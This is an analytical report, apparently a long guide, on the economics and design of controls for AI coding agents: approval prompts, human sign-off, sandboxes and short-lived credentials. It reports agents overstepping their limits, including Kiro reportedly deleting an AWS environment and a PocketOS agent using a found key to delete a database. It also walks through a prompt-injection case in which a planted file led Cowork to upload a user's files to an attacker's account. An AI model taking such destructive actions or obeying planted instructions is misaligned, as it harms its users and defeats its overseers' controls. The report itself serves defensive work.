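Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, up from the 93% it reported in March. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex. The rate alone doesn't prove that, because if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive person would approve 99.9% of prompts. The planted command is better evidence because the right answer was always to refuse it.

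The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task, which shows that they engage with the question. The figure is not an estimate of recall, because rejected plans are usually not dangerous and the developer may just want the work done differently. A plan describes the purpose of the work in ordinary language and arrives while the developer is still thinking about the task. Spending five minutes on a plan costs about $8, roughly the same as one interruption in the example, and a good objection can prevent hours of unwanted work. However, the agent may not keep to the plan, so a team still needs a control on the actions themselves.

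Whether an approval prompt is worthwhile depends on the share of dangerous actions the person stops and the cost of their time. In the running example, the expected damage is $2.00 per action (a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $2,000). A person who stops 13.6% of dangerous actions prevents about 27 cents of that. This is more than the 14-cent cost of a click when the developer is already watching, but less than the $8.47 cost of interrupting someone. A person who stops 5% prevents 10 cents, which is less than the cost of the click. If a reviewer model has already checked the action, a person prevents about one more cent of damage.

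The same arithmetic justifies some prompts. At 13.6% recall, an $8.47 interruption pays for itself once the expected damage exceeds about $62 per action. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a database worth $168,000, the estimate from the PocketOS example, is an expected loss of $168. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Amazon's outages

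Amazon's top security engineer has also argued that human review becomes unreliable when people have to do it repeatedly, according to *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026). A few months earlier, Amazon had added human review in response to a series of outages.

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) in China went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to Engadget's summary of that report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had given Kiro a change to make, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee quoted by The Stack said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

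Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions). It said the event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. It also rejected the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage.

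The two accounts differ more on blame than on events. Amazon did not deny that Kiro was in use, and the employees' version is consistent with an engineer having too much access. A narrower role would have limited the damage whether the engineer or the agent chose to delete the environment. Amazon added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. If the review happens once, when someone asks for access, it slows work far less than a prompt before every action.

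The retail outages of March 2026 were much larger. NDTV, relaying Business Insider's report on internal documents, gives figures for two of them:

| Date | What happened | Reported lost orders | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Wrong delivery times at checkout, about 1.6 million errors | 120,000 | Amazon's AI assistant Q, in part |
| 5 March | Shoppers could not check out for about six hours | 6.3 million | A production change that skipped the formal documentation and approval process |

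The second outage accounts for about 98% of the lost orders in the table, and the reported documents don't link it to AI. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

Some internal Amazon documents described AI as a larger factor in the outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that a document for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the line before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, also acknowledged in a note that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for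 using generative AI. These documents may explain why Amazon's managers were worried, but they don't show that AI caused the 5 March outage.

### Ninety days of "controlled friction"

Treadwell announced rules that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the roughly 335 most important retail systems. For 90 days, engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that enforced Amazon's central reliability rules. Meanwhile, the company would invest in more lasting safeguards, some rule-based and some using agents.

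Early reports instead described a rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this and also denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Both denials are compatible with the reset, because its reported rules depended on which system a change touched, not on who or what wrote it. That is a sensible basis, since an outage at checkout costs the same whether a person or an agent caused it.

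Suppose each of the 335 systems receives ten changes a week, and the reset adds 45 minutes of staff time and an extra working day of waiting to each change. At the earlier rates of $100 an hour for staff time and $20 an hour for waiting, that costs $235 per change, or about $10 million over 13 weeks. If half of the 6.3 million lost orders came back later and Amazon lost $3 on each of the others, the outage cost about $9.5 million. On these invented figures, the reset had to prevent roughly one such outage to pay for itself.

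The 90 days ended around June 2026, and Amazon does not appear to have published the results. Even a fall in outages would be hard to interpret, because companies impose such rules after an unusually bad stretch, and a quieter one often follows anyway. Amazon also changed reviews, paperwork and automated checks at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not show which of them helped. The change of 5 March had skipped an existing approval process, so the most useful step may have been to make that process impossible to skip.

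### Evidence from other companies

The best-known evidence on change approval comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams about how they work. DORA distinguishes peer review, in which a teammate examines a change during development, from external approval by a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that authorises changes). DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that, in results from 2019, external approval was associated with slower delivery. DORA found no evidence that a more formal external process was associated with a lower change failure rate, the share of changes that cause problems in production.

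The 2018 book *Accelerate* similarly linked external approval to longer lead times (the time a change takes to reach users), less frequent releases and slower recovery from outages. In a passage reproduced by Vinta Software, the book calls external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

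DORA's explanation is that approval makes each release larger. If a team finishes 20 changes a week and a board meets every two weeks, about 40 changes go live together. If the site then fails, engineers have about 40 changes to check, and undoing the release also removes the changes that worked. Board members also don't know the code well enough to foresee many of the faults.

Surveys can't establish that approval boards cause these results. A company with fragile systems has more reason to create a board, which would make boards look worse than they are and could hide a real benefit. The failure rate also gives a misplaced button the same weight as a deleted database, so a board that stopped one ruinous change every few years would hardly alter the rate, even though it might save more money than it cost.

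*The New Change Management*, by the analyst firm Forrester, partly addresses the second problem because it also looked at availability, the share of time that a service is up. Effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, but sending every change to a board showed no correlation with availability or failure rates. Sending every change is probably the problem, because a board that spends its time on trivial requests has less attention for dangerous ones. DORA recommends flagging high-risk changes early and giving them extra scrutiny.

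DORA also warns against responding to outages with more process, because longer waits produce larger and riskier releases. Amazon's reset resembles this kind of response, but it was temporary, covered a limited set of critical systems, and came with automated checks. It may still have led to larger, riskier releases if engineers began saving up changes to go through fewer reviews, which Amazon could check in its release records.

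### When agents fill the review queue

Most of this evidence predates coding agents, which produce changes faster than people can read them. DORA's 2025 survey found that AI increased the amount of software teams delivered but often reduced stability (Harvey, 2025, *DORA 2025*). Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvements were real but not huge. The survey measured outcomes differently from the previous year's, so their results are not directly comparable.

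DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking generated code. It warns that unless testing and change approval grow with the volume of code, finished work will pile up waiting for manual security reviews. The report makes an argument about how companies adopt AI but offers no new measurement of approval boards, so the 2019 finding has not yet been tested directly with agents.

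Queueing theory explains why the pile-up can be sudden. If a reviewer can handle m changes a day and n arrive, and both vary at random, a change spends on average 1/(m − n) days waiting and under review. For a reviewer who can handle ten a day, that is a fifth of a day when five arrive and a full day when nine arrive. If an agent doubles the original five to ten, the queue grows without limit. A team whose sign-off rule caused little delay in 2024 may therefore find the same rule unworkable after adopting agents.

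Recent industry data fits this pattern. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a JetBrains report in which teams describe pressure on reviews and worries about reliability. CircleCI, which sells software for building and testing code, analysed more than 22 million automated workflows from August 2026. The number running on a typical day on feature branches, where developers keep unfinished work, had risen 40% since the first quarter. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in CircleCI's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports that most teams were not shipping correspondingly faster. Both companies sell tools for this part of the work, so they have an interest in describing it as a bottleneck.

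Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company revised other parts of its process: testing, monitoring and the capacity to roll back changes. Better tests lower the chance that a bad change gets through, and a quick rollback lowers the loss when one does. Neither makes releases depend on how many more changes a person can review in a day.

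### When a human gate earns its cost

A human gate is worth having when the expected damage is large enough to justify the reviewer's time and the wait. This table compares four gates. The recall figures for prompts come from Anthropic's experiment, with the early-session figure used for the rare prompt. The 30% recall for sign-offs is a guess. A sign-off costs $185, based on 15 minutes of the reviewer's time and a wait of one working day. The table excludes false stops.

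| Gate | Expected damage per request | Recall | Loss prevented | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a routine command | $2 | 13.6% | $0.27 | $8.47 | −$8.20 |
| Prompt before deleting a storage volume | $1,680 | 17% | $286 | $8.47 | +$277 |
| Outside sign-off on a routine code change | $20 | 30% | $6 | $185 | −$179 |
| Outside sign-off on a change to the live database | $1,680 | 30% | $504 | $185 | +$319 |

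The $1,680 figure is based on the assumption that one request in 100 would cause a loss of $168,000. If the team could undo the deletion for a few hundred dollars, the expected damage would fall to a few dollars, and neither gate would be worth its cost.

The two worthwhile gates also have to stay rare, because a developer who has just approved 50 routine prompts may approve deleting a volume out of habit. The gates work better if the reviewer knows something that an automated check does not, such as whether a customer is about to run payroll on the database. The request should state what would be lost, for example "deletes 40,000 live bookings, no backup", so that the reviewer doesn't have to work it out from a bare command.

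Some approval gates are compulsory because regulations often require segregation of duties, meaning that someone other than the author must approve a change. DORA considers peer review sufficient for this, as long as the team records it in its development platform. Agents complicate the rule, because a developer who directs an agent and then approves its code has arguably controlled the change from start to finish. The safer interpretation is that a second person must approve the change.

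A team can measure the recall of its gates as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally planting harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many the approvers stop. If they stop 15 out of 50, recall is about 30%, and the true figure is probably between 19% and 44%. Even at 19%, the database sign-off in the table would prevent about $319 of expected loss at a cost of $185.

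## Running the agent in a sandbox

Unlike an approval prompt, a sandbox works even if nobody reads the command. It avoids interruptions but adds computing time and set-up work, and the amount it adds depends on how strongly the team isolates the agent.

### From process rules to virtual machines

When a program opens a file or a network connection, it sends a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The main kinds of sandbox differ in how they limit those requests.

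The lightest kind of sandbox applies rules to an ordinary process. Each command starts with a list of the folders it can read, the folders it can change and the destinations it can contact, and the operating system blocks everything else. macOS includes Seatbelt for this, and bubblewrap does a similar job on Linux. The command still uses the developer's own kernel and installed tools, so it runs at almost full speed. Wang and Zheng (2026) built a Linux sandbox of this kind and tested it in *Sandlock*. It added about 5 milliseconds to a command, and a database inside it handled as many requests as one outside. Running the same command in a new Docker container took 44 times as long.

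A container packages a program with the files and libraries it needs and hides the rest of the machine from it. Containers on one machine share its kernel, so a kernel crash stops all of them. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent crashed the kernel on the platform where the AI company DeepSeek runs its agents. The agent was running an ordinary text search over the whole file system when it read a special system file that triggered a kernel bug. gVisor reduces this danger by running a substitute kernel as an ordinary program, which handles the container's requests and passes only a limited set to the real kernel.

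A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives each sandbox its own kernel on simulated hardware. Firecracker, which runs microVMs, keeps start-up short by simulating only a few devices. An agent that crashes or takes over its kernel would still have to break out of the virtual machine to affect anything else. A full virtual machine simulates a complete computer, so it can run Android or a graphical desktop. Huang and colleagues rank it as using the most resources but give no start-up time.

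In *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), Moore and Zenla compared several of these sandboxes on one machine. They work for Edera, which sells a competing product. The first row of this table comes from Wang and Zheng, and the rest come from Moore and Zenla.

| Sandbox | Start-up | Slowdown by type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Process rules (Sandlock) | 5 ms per command | Database: none measurable |
| Docker container | 0.57 s | Baseline for the rows below |
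| gVisor container | 0.68 s | Calculation: none. Web server: nearly 15 times as long |
| Kata Containers (microVM) | 1.9 s | Calculation: none |
| Firecracker (microVM) | 2.4 s | Calculation: half speed |

Firecracker probably ran at half speed because the test set-up did not make good use of the four processors. Compiling the Linux kernel is closer to a coding agent's work, and it took at least 1.6 times as long under gVisor and Kata as under Docker. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports milder effects from a healthcare company's agents, with gVisor adding 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20% to 40% overhead on sequential file reads. This overhead matters little when the model takes up to three seconds to answer, but it would matter more for an agent that spends its time compiling.

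Published start-up times also depend on when timing stops. Firecracker's 2.4 seconds covers everything up to a running container, whereas *Tracekit Box* (2026) reports that the virtual machine alone boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Rivet's *Benchmarks* gives E2B, a hosting service built on Firecracker, a median of 0.44 seconds, with one start in 100 taking more than 3.15 seconds, but Rivet sells a rival product. The Code, a newsletter, measured 0.61 seconds for E2B in August 2026, about four times the advertised boot time.

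Preparing the project usually adds much more delay than the sandbox itself. Cloudflare, which rents out sandboxes, reports that starting one, copying a project into it and installing the project's libraries takes 30 seconds, while restoring the same environment from a backup takes two seconds. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that start-up took 31% to 48% of the total time across 144 coding tasks, even without counting downloads. Most of that time was spent adapting container images of several gigabytes. A team can therefore save more time by keeping a prepared environment ready than by choosing a lighter sandbox.

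Memory limits how many sandboxes fit on one machine. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the agent program used about 185 megabytes, but some test runs pushed the total to between 2 and 4 gigabytes for a second or two. A machine with 128 gigabytes holds only 32 sandboxes if each reserves 4 gigabytes. DeepSeek fits far more by letting sandboxes share spare capacity. Huang and colleagues report up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server, partly because about 90% of sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processing power they request.

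Sharing a machine can distort results for agents that test how fast code runs. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-scored the same solutions on a crowded machine, and the scores rose by 77% on average, with large errors in both directions. Its system delays a command until the machine has room for it, which cut the average error to 4%.

### The cost of a short task and a long one

LogRocket lists a hosted sandbox at 10.8 cents per processor-hour plus 2.52 cents per gigabyte-hour of memory. A sandbox with two processors and 4 gigabytes of memory therefore costs about 32 cents an hour. A team that runs its own microVMs on Amazon's cloud may have to rent a whole physical server, which Moore and Zenla price at more than $4 an hour. If 20 sandboxes share that server, each costs about 20 cents an hour.

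The next table shows what two tasks cost in the hosted sandbox if, as assumed earlier, an hour's delay costs $20, and if commands take up a fifth of each task's time and run 30% slower. That slowdown is between the results for pure calculation and for compiling the kernel.

| Cost | 8-minute task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the normal running time | $0.04 | $2.53 |
| 30 seconds of preparation | $0.17 | $0.17 |
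| Slower commands | $0.16 | $9.60 |
| **Total** | **$0.37** | **$12.30** |

Restoring a backup in two seconds would cut the preparation cost from 17 cents to 1 cent. That matters for the short task but hardly for the long one, where the team should first measure how much its own builds and tests slow down.

Process rules on the developer's own machine cost even less. If the agent runs five commands a minute and the rules delay each one by 5 milliseconds, they add about a tenth of a cent to the short task and 7 cents to the long one. One approval prompt that interrupts a developer cost $8.47 in the earlier example, as much as 23 short tasks in a hosted sandbox.

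Rent can still become a large part of an agent's running cost. Li and colleagues found that processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% with the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. These shares overstate the price of isolation, because an agent needs a computer even without a sandbox. But as models get cheaper, avoiding idle time matters more. Cloudflare charges for processor time only when a sandbox uses it. With that billing, a sandbox that is busy 5% of the time would cost 11 cents an hour at the rates above instead of 32.

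### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of three products, depending on what the agent needs to access and whether the user can judge a risky command.

Anthropic's chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers and keeps the files only for the session. The agent cannot access the user's computer, so the security work went mainly into protecting the servers and keeping customers isolated from each other. This setup makes the agent less useful because it has no lasting workspace and cannot access the user's own files.

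Claude Code needs the developer's files and tools, so it runs on the developer's machine. At first, developers had to approve every file change, shell command and network request. Anthropic then added a sandbox that restricts processes using Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Sandboxed commands can read files and write to the project folder, but by default they cannot use the network. Reading is unrestricted, so a team still has to block access to folders that hold passwords or keys.

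Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom can't tell whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic therefore ran the agent in a full virtual machine that contains only the folder the user selects and the agent's own settings. In the first version, the virtual machine also ran the agent loop, the program that sends the conversation to the model and carries out the model's choices. No program outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception, but Cowork didn't work at all if the virtual machine failed to start.

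Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and kept the agent's code inside the virtual machine. The agent can now help the user fix the virtual machine when it fails. Suppose one session in 200 fails to start, and an employee paid $100 an hour loses half an hour each time. The lost time adds an average of 25 cents per session, or 2.5 cents if the agent helps fix the problem in three minutes.

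Anthropic judged the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the agent's code can reach. It also moved local tool servers, programs that connect an agent to things like databases, out of the virtual machine because updates kept breaking them and some had to communicate with other programs on the computer. As a result, an administrator has to decide which of these servers to trust.

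### How a boundary saves time

Anthropic reports that adding the sandbox to Claude Code cut approval prompts by 84%. In the earlier example, an agent raised six prompts per hour of work and waited 15 minutes for each answer. An 84% cut would leave about one prompt an hour, and the agent would work 81% of the time instead of 40%. At $8.47 per prompt, this would save about $43 per hour of work.

That would not be enough for an overnight run. The agent would work for about an hour on average before its first prompt, instead of ten minutes, and then wait until morning. The 84% figure also comes from the vendor, Anthropic, which doesn't explain how it measured the fall, and a count of prompts doesn't measure harmful incidents.

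A sandbox should nevertheless reduce both risk and delay. In the running example, it cuts the expected damage per action from $2.00 to $0.10, less than the $0.14 cost of an approval click. Asking for approval would therefore lose money even if the developer caught every dangerous command.

The team can then require approval only when the agent needs to act outside the sandbox. But it should keep the approval prompts for actions inside the sandbox if the sandbox holds a key that can delete the live database.

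### Costs that do not appear on the bill

A sandbox that starts in milliseconds can still take hours to configure. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 33 current and former sandbox users. Eight had trouble with networking, eight had trouble recreating their usual tools and logins, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. Prasakis recruited respondents informally, largely through his own contacts, so the survey is better evidence of which problems occur than of how common they are.

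Getting a tool to work in the sandbox often takes only a small fix. Wang and Zheng ran Python and several common build and test tools unchanged after allowing access to the tools' temporary folders. If each new tool takes 20 minutes to sort out, ten tools cost about $330. That is 33 cents per task over 1,000 tasks, but $3.30 per task for a developer who does the same work alone for 100 tasks. Sharing one tested configuration across the team avoids most of this cost.

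Blocked network calls cost more when a tool keeps waiting for an answer. At $20 an hour, a download that takes two minutes to time out costs 67 cents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training sandboxes that avoid this delay by rejecting the request immediately and giving a reason. They include ready-made rules for common package registries, the services from which developers download libraries. An audit mode records what a rule would block without blocking it, so a team can find mistakes in its rules before they cause a task to fail.

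Some legitimate tasks cannot succeed inside a strict sandbox. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested coding agents on tasks such as uploading a status report. Their strictest sandbox prevented all observed harm from attacks, but harmless tasks succeeded in only 6 of 8 cases in one set and 12 of 24 in another. They designed the tasks to create this conflict, so ordinary work should fail less often. Yet even a 2% failure rate adds 50 cents per task if each failure takes an engineer 15 minutes, which is more than the 37-cent total cost of the short task.

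These failures can be hard to recognise because the agent sees only an ordinary error, such as a read-only folder or a refused operation. It may then spend time trying to fix something the team blocked on purpose. The benchmark in *Permission Denied* (2026) checks each sandbox before the agent starts, confirming that forbidden operations fail and permitted ones work. If a check fails, it discards that sandbox and starts a new one. A team could run similar checks at the start of each session to avoid blaming the agent for a broken sandbox.

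Isolation can also hide the agent from a company's own security software. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork found that this software registered the virtual machine as a single process and couldn't monitor what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

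Connecting those logs to a company's monitoring system might take an engineer three days, or $2,400. The larger cost is the added damage if the company discovers an attack later. If late discovery raised the average loss inside the sandbox from $100 to $300, the expected damage would rise from 10 to 30 cents per action, and a 14-cent click could again be worthwhile. Some companies can't accept the gap because their compliance rules require them to monitor every computer. Process rules avoid most of this problem, since each command remains an ordinary process on the developer's machine.

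### What a sandbox does not stop

The agent can still damage any files it needs to change. SideKernel, the microVM sandbox that Prasakis built, gives the agent the current project folder, and he lists the risk that it destroys everything there as one he accepts. Cowork lets users make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. Under the second setting, an agent can still overwrite a file with nonsense. Sandlock can hold back all changes until someone accepts them, though that person then has to review them.

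An easier precaution for code is to send finished changes regularly to a server the agent cannot erase. If the developer does this every hour, the agent can destroy only about an hour's work. The developer also has to include files that version control normally skips, such as local databases and private settings.

A boundary can't stop code that runs before it is in place. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project whose settings file contained a command. Claude Code read the file at start-up and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. It now waits for the user's answer before processing a project's settings.

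Data can also leave through a destination the team has allowed. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service at api.anthropic.com because the model runs there. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file carried hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network filter let the upload through because its destination was on the list of allowed addresses.

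Anthropic fixed this by putting a proxy, a program that relays and inspects network traffic, inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries that session's token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic could not easily make this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. The company concluded that allowing a domain gives the agent access to every function behind it, including functions the product never needed.

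The same problem affects other services. A code-hosting site that lets the agent download a library may also let it publish a file. Package registries can also reveal more than a team intends. *Avalon-M1* found that one registry would serve later versions of the project an agent was supposed to repair, including the finished fix.

A team can narrow the permission by checking what each request does. *Avalon-M1*'s proxy inspects the address and type of each request, so it can allow downloads from a site but refuse uploads. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a relay that forwards only requests for the model's answers, which blocks access to file storage on the same service. These checks take extra work to set up and maintain. Wang and Zheng's proxy needs the programs in the sandbox to trust a special certificate for encrypted traffic, and somebody has to update the rules when a service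 changes.

Checking the content of permitted uploads is harder still. When Singh and Srinivasa let a program outside the sandbox send approved requests, the harmless uploads worked again, but so did uploads containing secrets. They then blocked any upload that contained a complete line from the secret file. All the harmless tasks still succeeded, but two attacks got through by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. Keeping the secret out of the sandbox is safer, for example by having a proxy outside add the credential to each approved request.

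Anthropic also found that its least reliable components were the ones it had built itself. Established isolation software such as gVisor held up across its products, while its own network filter let the files out. A team that writes its own proxy should budget for testing it. A week of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $4,000, more than renting the example's hosted sandbox continuously for a year.

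## Giving the agent short-lived credentials

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but an outside service will still carry out any request that a valid key permits. If the agent's key can delete the live database, the cloud provider will delete it no matter how well the team has isolated the agent. To limit that damage, the team has to restrict what the credential allows, shorten how long it works, or avoid giving it to the agent at all.

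Many organisations have not given their agents short-lived credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which are usually long-lived, and that only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

### From proof of identity to an expired token

Suppose an agent has to open a firewall port so that a new service can receive traffic. With short-lived credentials, the change takes five steps:

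1. The program running the agent proves what it is, using evidence from its machine instead of a stored password.
2. It sends a request to a broker, a separate service that decides who gets which credentials. The request names the firewall and the port.
3. The broker checks the request against the team's rules. If they allow it, the broker asks the cloud provider for a token that permits this kind of change, on this firewall, for 15 minutes.
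4. The agent, or the broker on its behalf, uses the token to open the port.
5. The token expires without anyone having to revoke it.

The first step relies on workload identity, which identifies a running program instead of a person. SPIFFE is a widely used standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is software that implements it. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes how a central SPIRE server checks each machine using, for example, a document from the cloud provider or a security chip. SPIRE then checks the program requesting a credential, gives it a short-lived certificate, and renews the certificate automatically.

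The certificate shows which program is making a request, but SPIFFE leaves it to other systems to decide what that program may do. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the certificate also can't guarantee what the program will do next. For example, an agent that has just read a malicious instruction still has a valid certificate.

Token exchange lets an agent use its identity to get a specific permission. Under the internet standard RFC 8693, a program presents one token and receives another, which can grant less access. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) uses SPIFFE to identify each agent session and token exchange to supply a short-lived token for one class of action. The new token can also name both the user and the agent. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, recommends this because many logs currently can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's.

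Cloud providers issue their own session tokens. On AWS, an approved program can take on a role for a limited time and with fewer permissions than the role normally has. The shortest AWS session lasts 900 seconds.

### What checking and minting cost

The firewall example comes from He and Yu's *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026). They built a broker and tested it on AWS and on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Before creating a token, the broker verifies a signed approval, makes sure nobody has already used it, and checks whether the target has changed since the approval.

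He and Yu timed 5,000 trials of each set-up on live AWS services, one request at a time. Their AWS tokens lasted 900 seconds and their Kubernetes tokens lasted 60. The total row gives the median.

| Step | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying the approval | 0.25 ms | 0.28 ms |
| Making sure it is unused | 3.2 ms | 3.2 ms |
| Checking the target's current state | 12.1 ms | 85.3 ms |
| Minting the token | 12.1 ms | 46.7 ms |
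| Recording the result | 0.55 ms | 1.42 ms |
| **Total** | **28.2 ms** | **136.9 ms** |

One passage in the paper gives 105.2 ms for minting credentials on AWS, but only 46.7 ms fits the reported total. The slowest 1% of AWS changes took at least 284 ms.

At $20 an hour for delay, 137 ms costs less than a tenth of a cent. The $8.47 spent on the approval prompt in the earlier example would cover the delay on about 11,000 of these changes.

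A design that doesn't contact a token service is faster still. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which the receiving service checks the token's signature itself. This added 0.22 ms per tool call, measured over 100 calls on a single machine. When one agent delegated work to another, it added 2.35 ms, or 0.086% of the total time, averaged over only ten runs. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports at most 0.03 ms for deciding whether to allow a call.

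In all three papers, the researchers measured their own prototypes. He and Yu's AWS result is the most useful for budgeting, because it includes real requests to a cloud provider. Even if a production system took ten times as long, the delay would cost less than a cent per change.

Rejecting requests unnecessarily could cost far more than the delay. In a simulated workload, He and Yu's broker at its strictest setting rejected 4.2% of requests because the target had changed in some way, even if only its description had been edited. If all those rejections were unnecessary and each cost $2, as in the original example, they would add an average of 8.4 cents per request. That is about 110 times the cost of the delay, so a team should have the broker ignore changes that don't affect the request.

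### How long a leaked token stays useful

If someone copies a token at a random moment in its lifetime, the copy stays usable for half that lifetime on average. That is 450 seconds for a 900-second token and 30 seconds for a 60-second token.

A standing key works until somebody revokes it, which may take years. In January 2026, GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked. Those keys had been usable for at least three years, about 210,000 times as long as a leaked 900-second token stays usable on average. The share had been nearly 70% a year earlier, so fewer than one in ten of the keys that worked then stopped working during the year.

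Agents may be adding to the number of leaked secrets. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of public commits (saved sets of code changes) made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It also found 24,008 different secrets, 2,117 of them valid, in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Following popular set-up guides often means putting keys directly in these files.

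GitGuardian benefits commercially from alarming figures, and the comparison of commits doesn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks, because developers decide what to publish and those who use an agent may write more code that connects to outside services. The finding that old keys still work is stronger evidence, since it comes from retesting the same keys.

How much a short life helps depends on how quickly a thief acts. Suppose the time before a thief tries the token follows an exponential distribution with mean m, and the token has a life of T. If it leaks at a random moment, the chance that the thief uses it before it expires is

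1 − (m/T)·(1 − e^(−T/m))

| Token life | Thief takes a day on average | An hour | A minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.03% | 0.8% | 37% |
| 15 minutes | 0.5% | 12% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 37% | 98% |

A short token lifetime offers good protection if a developer accidentally publishes a token and a stranger finds it the next day. It offers much less against software that tries stolen tokens within a minute, and none against an attacker who still controls the agent's program, because that program can request a new token. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) adds that a thief can repeat an operation, such as a hotel booking, for as long as a token works.

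Suppose a team leaks one key every two years, thieves find one leaked key in five, and each misuse costs $50,000. Standing keys then cost the team an expected $5,000 a year. If thieves take an hour on average to find a key, 15-minute tokens reduce that cost to about $600, saving roughly $4,400 a year.

### Why the scope has to be narrow too

An agent can make a damaging mistake with a valid token it was given, without stealing one. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a 900-second token lasts long enough for 100 such deletions in a row, and a 60-second token lasts long enough for six.

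Expiry helps with forgotten keys. If the key that the PocketOS agent found in a file had been a 15-minute token, it would probably have expired long before the agent found it. But a token limited to its intended purpose, managing web domains, would have prevented the deletion even if it had still been valid.

In the earlier near-miss example, expected losses from deletions were up to about $100,000 a year. If narrower tokens removed 90% of that risk, they would save up to $90,000 a year, about 20 times as much as shorter token lifetimes would. Both figures are based on invented numbers, but narrowing scope should come first wherever a mistaken deletion is a bigger risk than a stolen key.

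Cloud permissions are sometimes too coarse to limit a token to the approved change. In He and Yu's example, AWS can limit a token to adding incoming rules on one firewall, but may not be able to limit it to port 443. Their broker therefore keeps the token, checks the port and address range itself, and forwards the request. This ensures only that the change matches the approval, so the broker would still carry out a harmful change if the earlier approval step had accepted it.

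Cancelling an approval also has limits. In He and Yu's tests, a cancellation took up to 5.2 seconds to reach the broker, which then stopped issuing new tokens. Tokens already issued could keep working until they expired.

### Keeping the real credential outside the sandbox

An agent can't leak a key it never receives. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code applies this idea to git, the tool developers use to save and share code. Inside the sandbox, git has only a limited credential for a proxy that Anthropic runs outside it. When the agent sends code, the proxy checks the credential and the request, such as whether the code is going to the permitted branch. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

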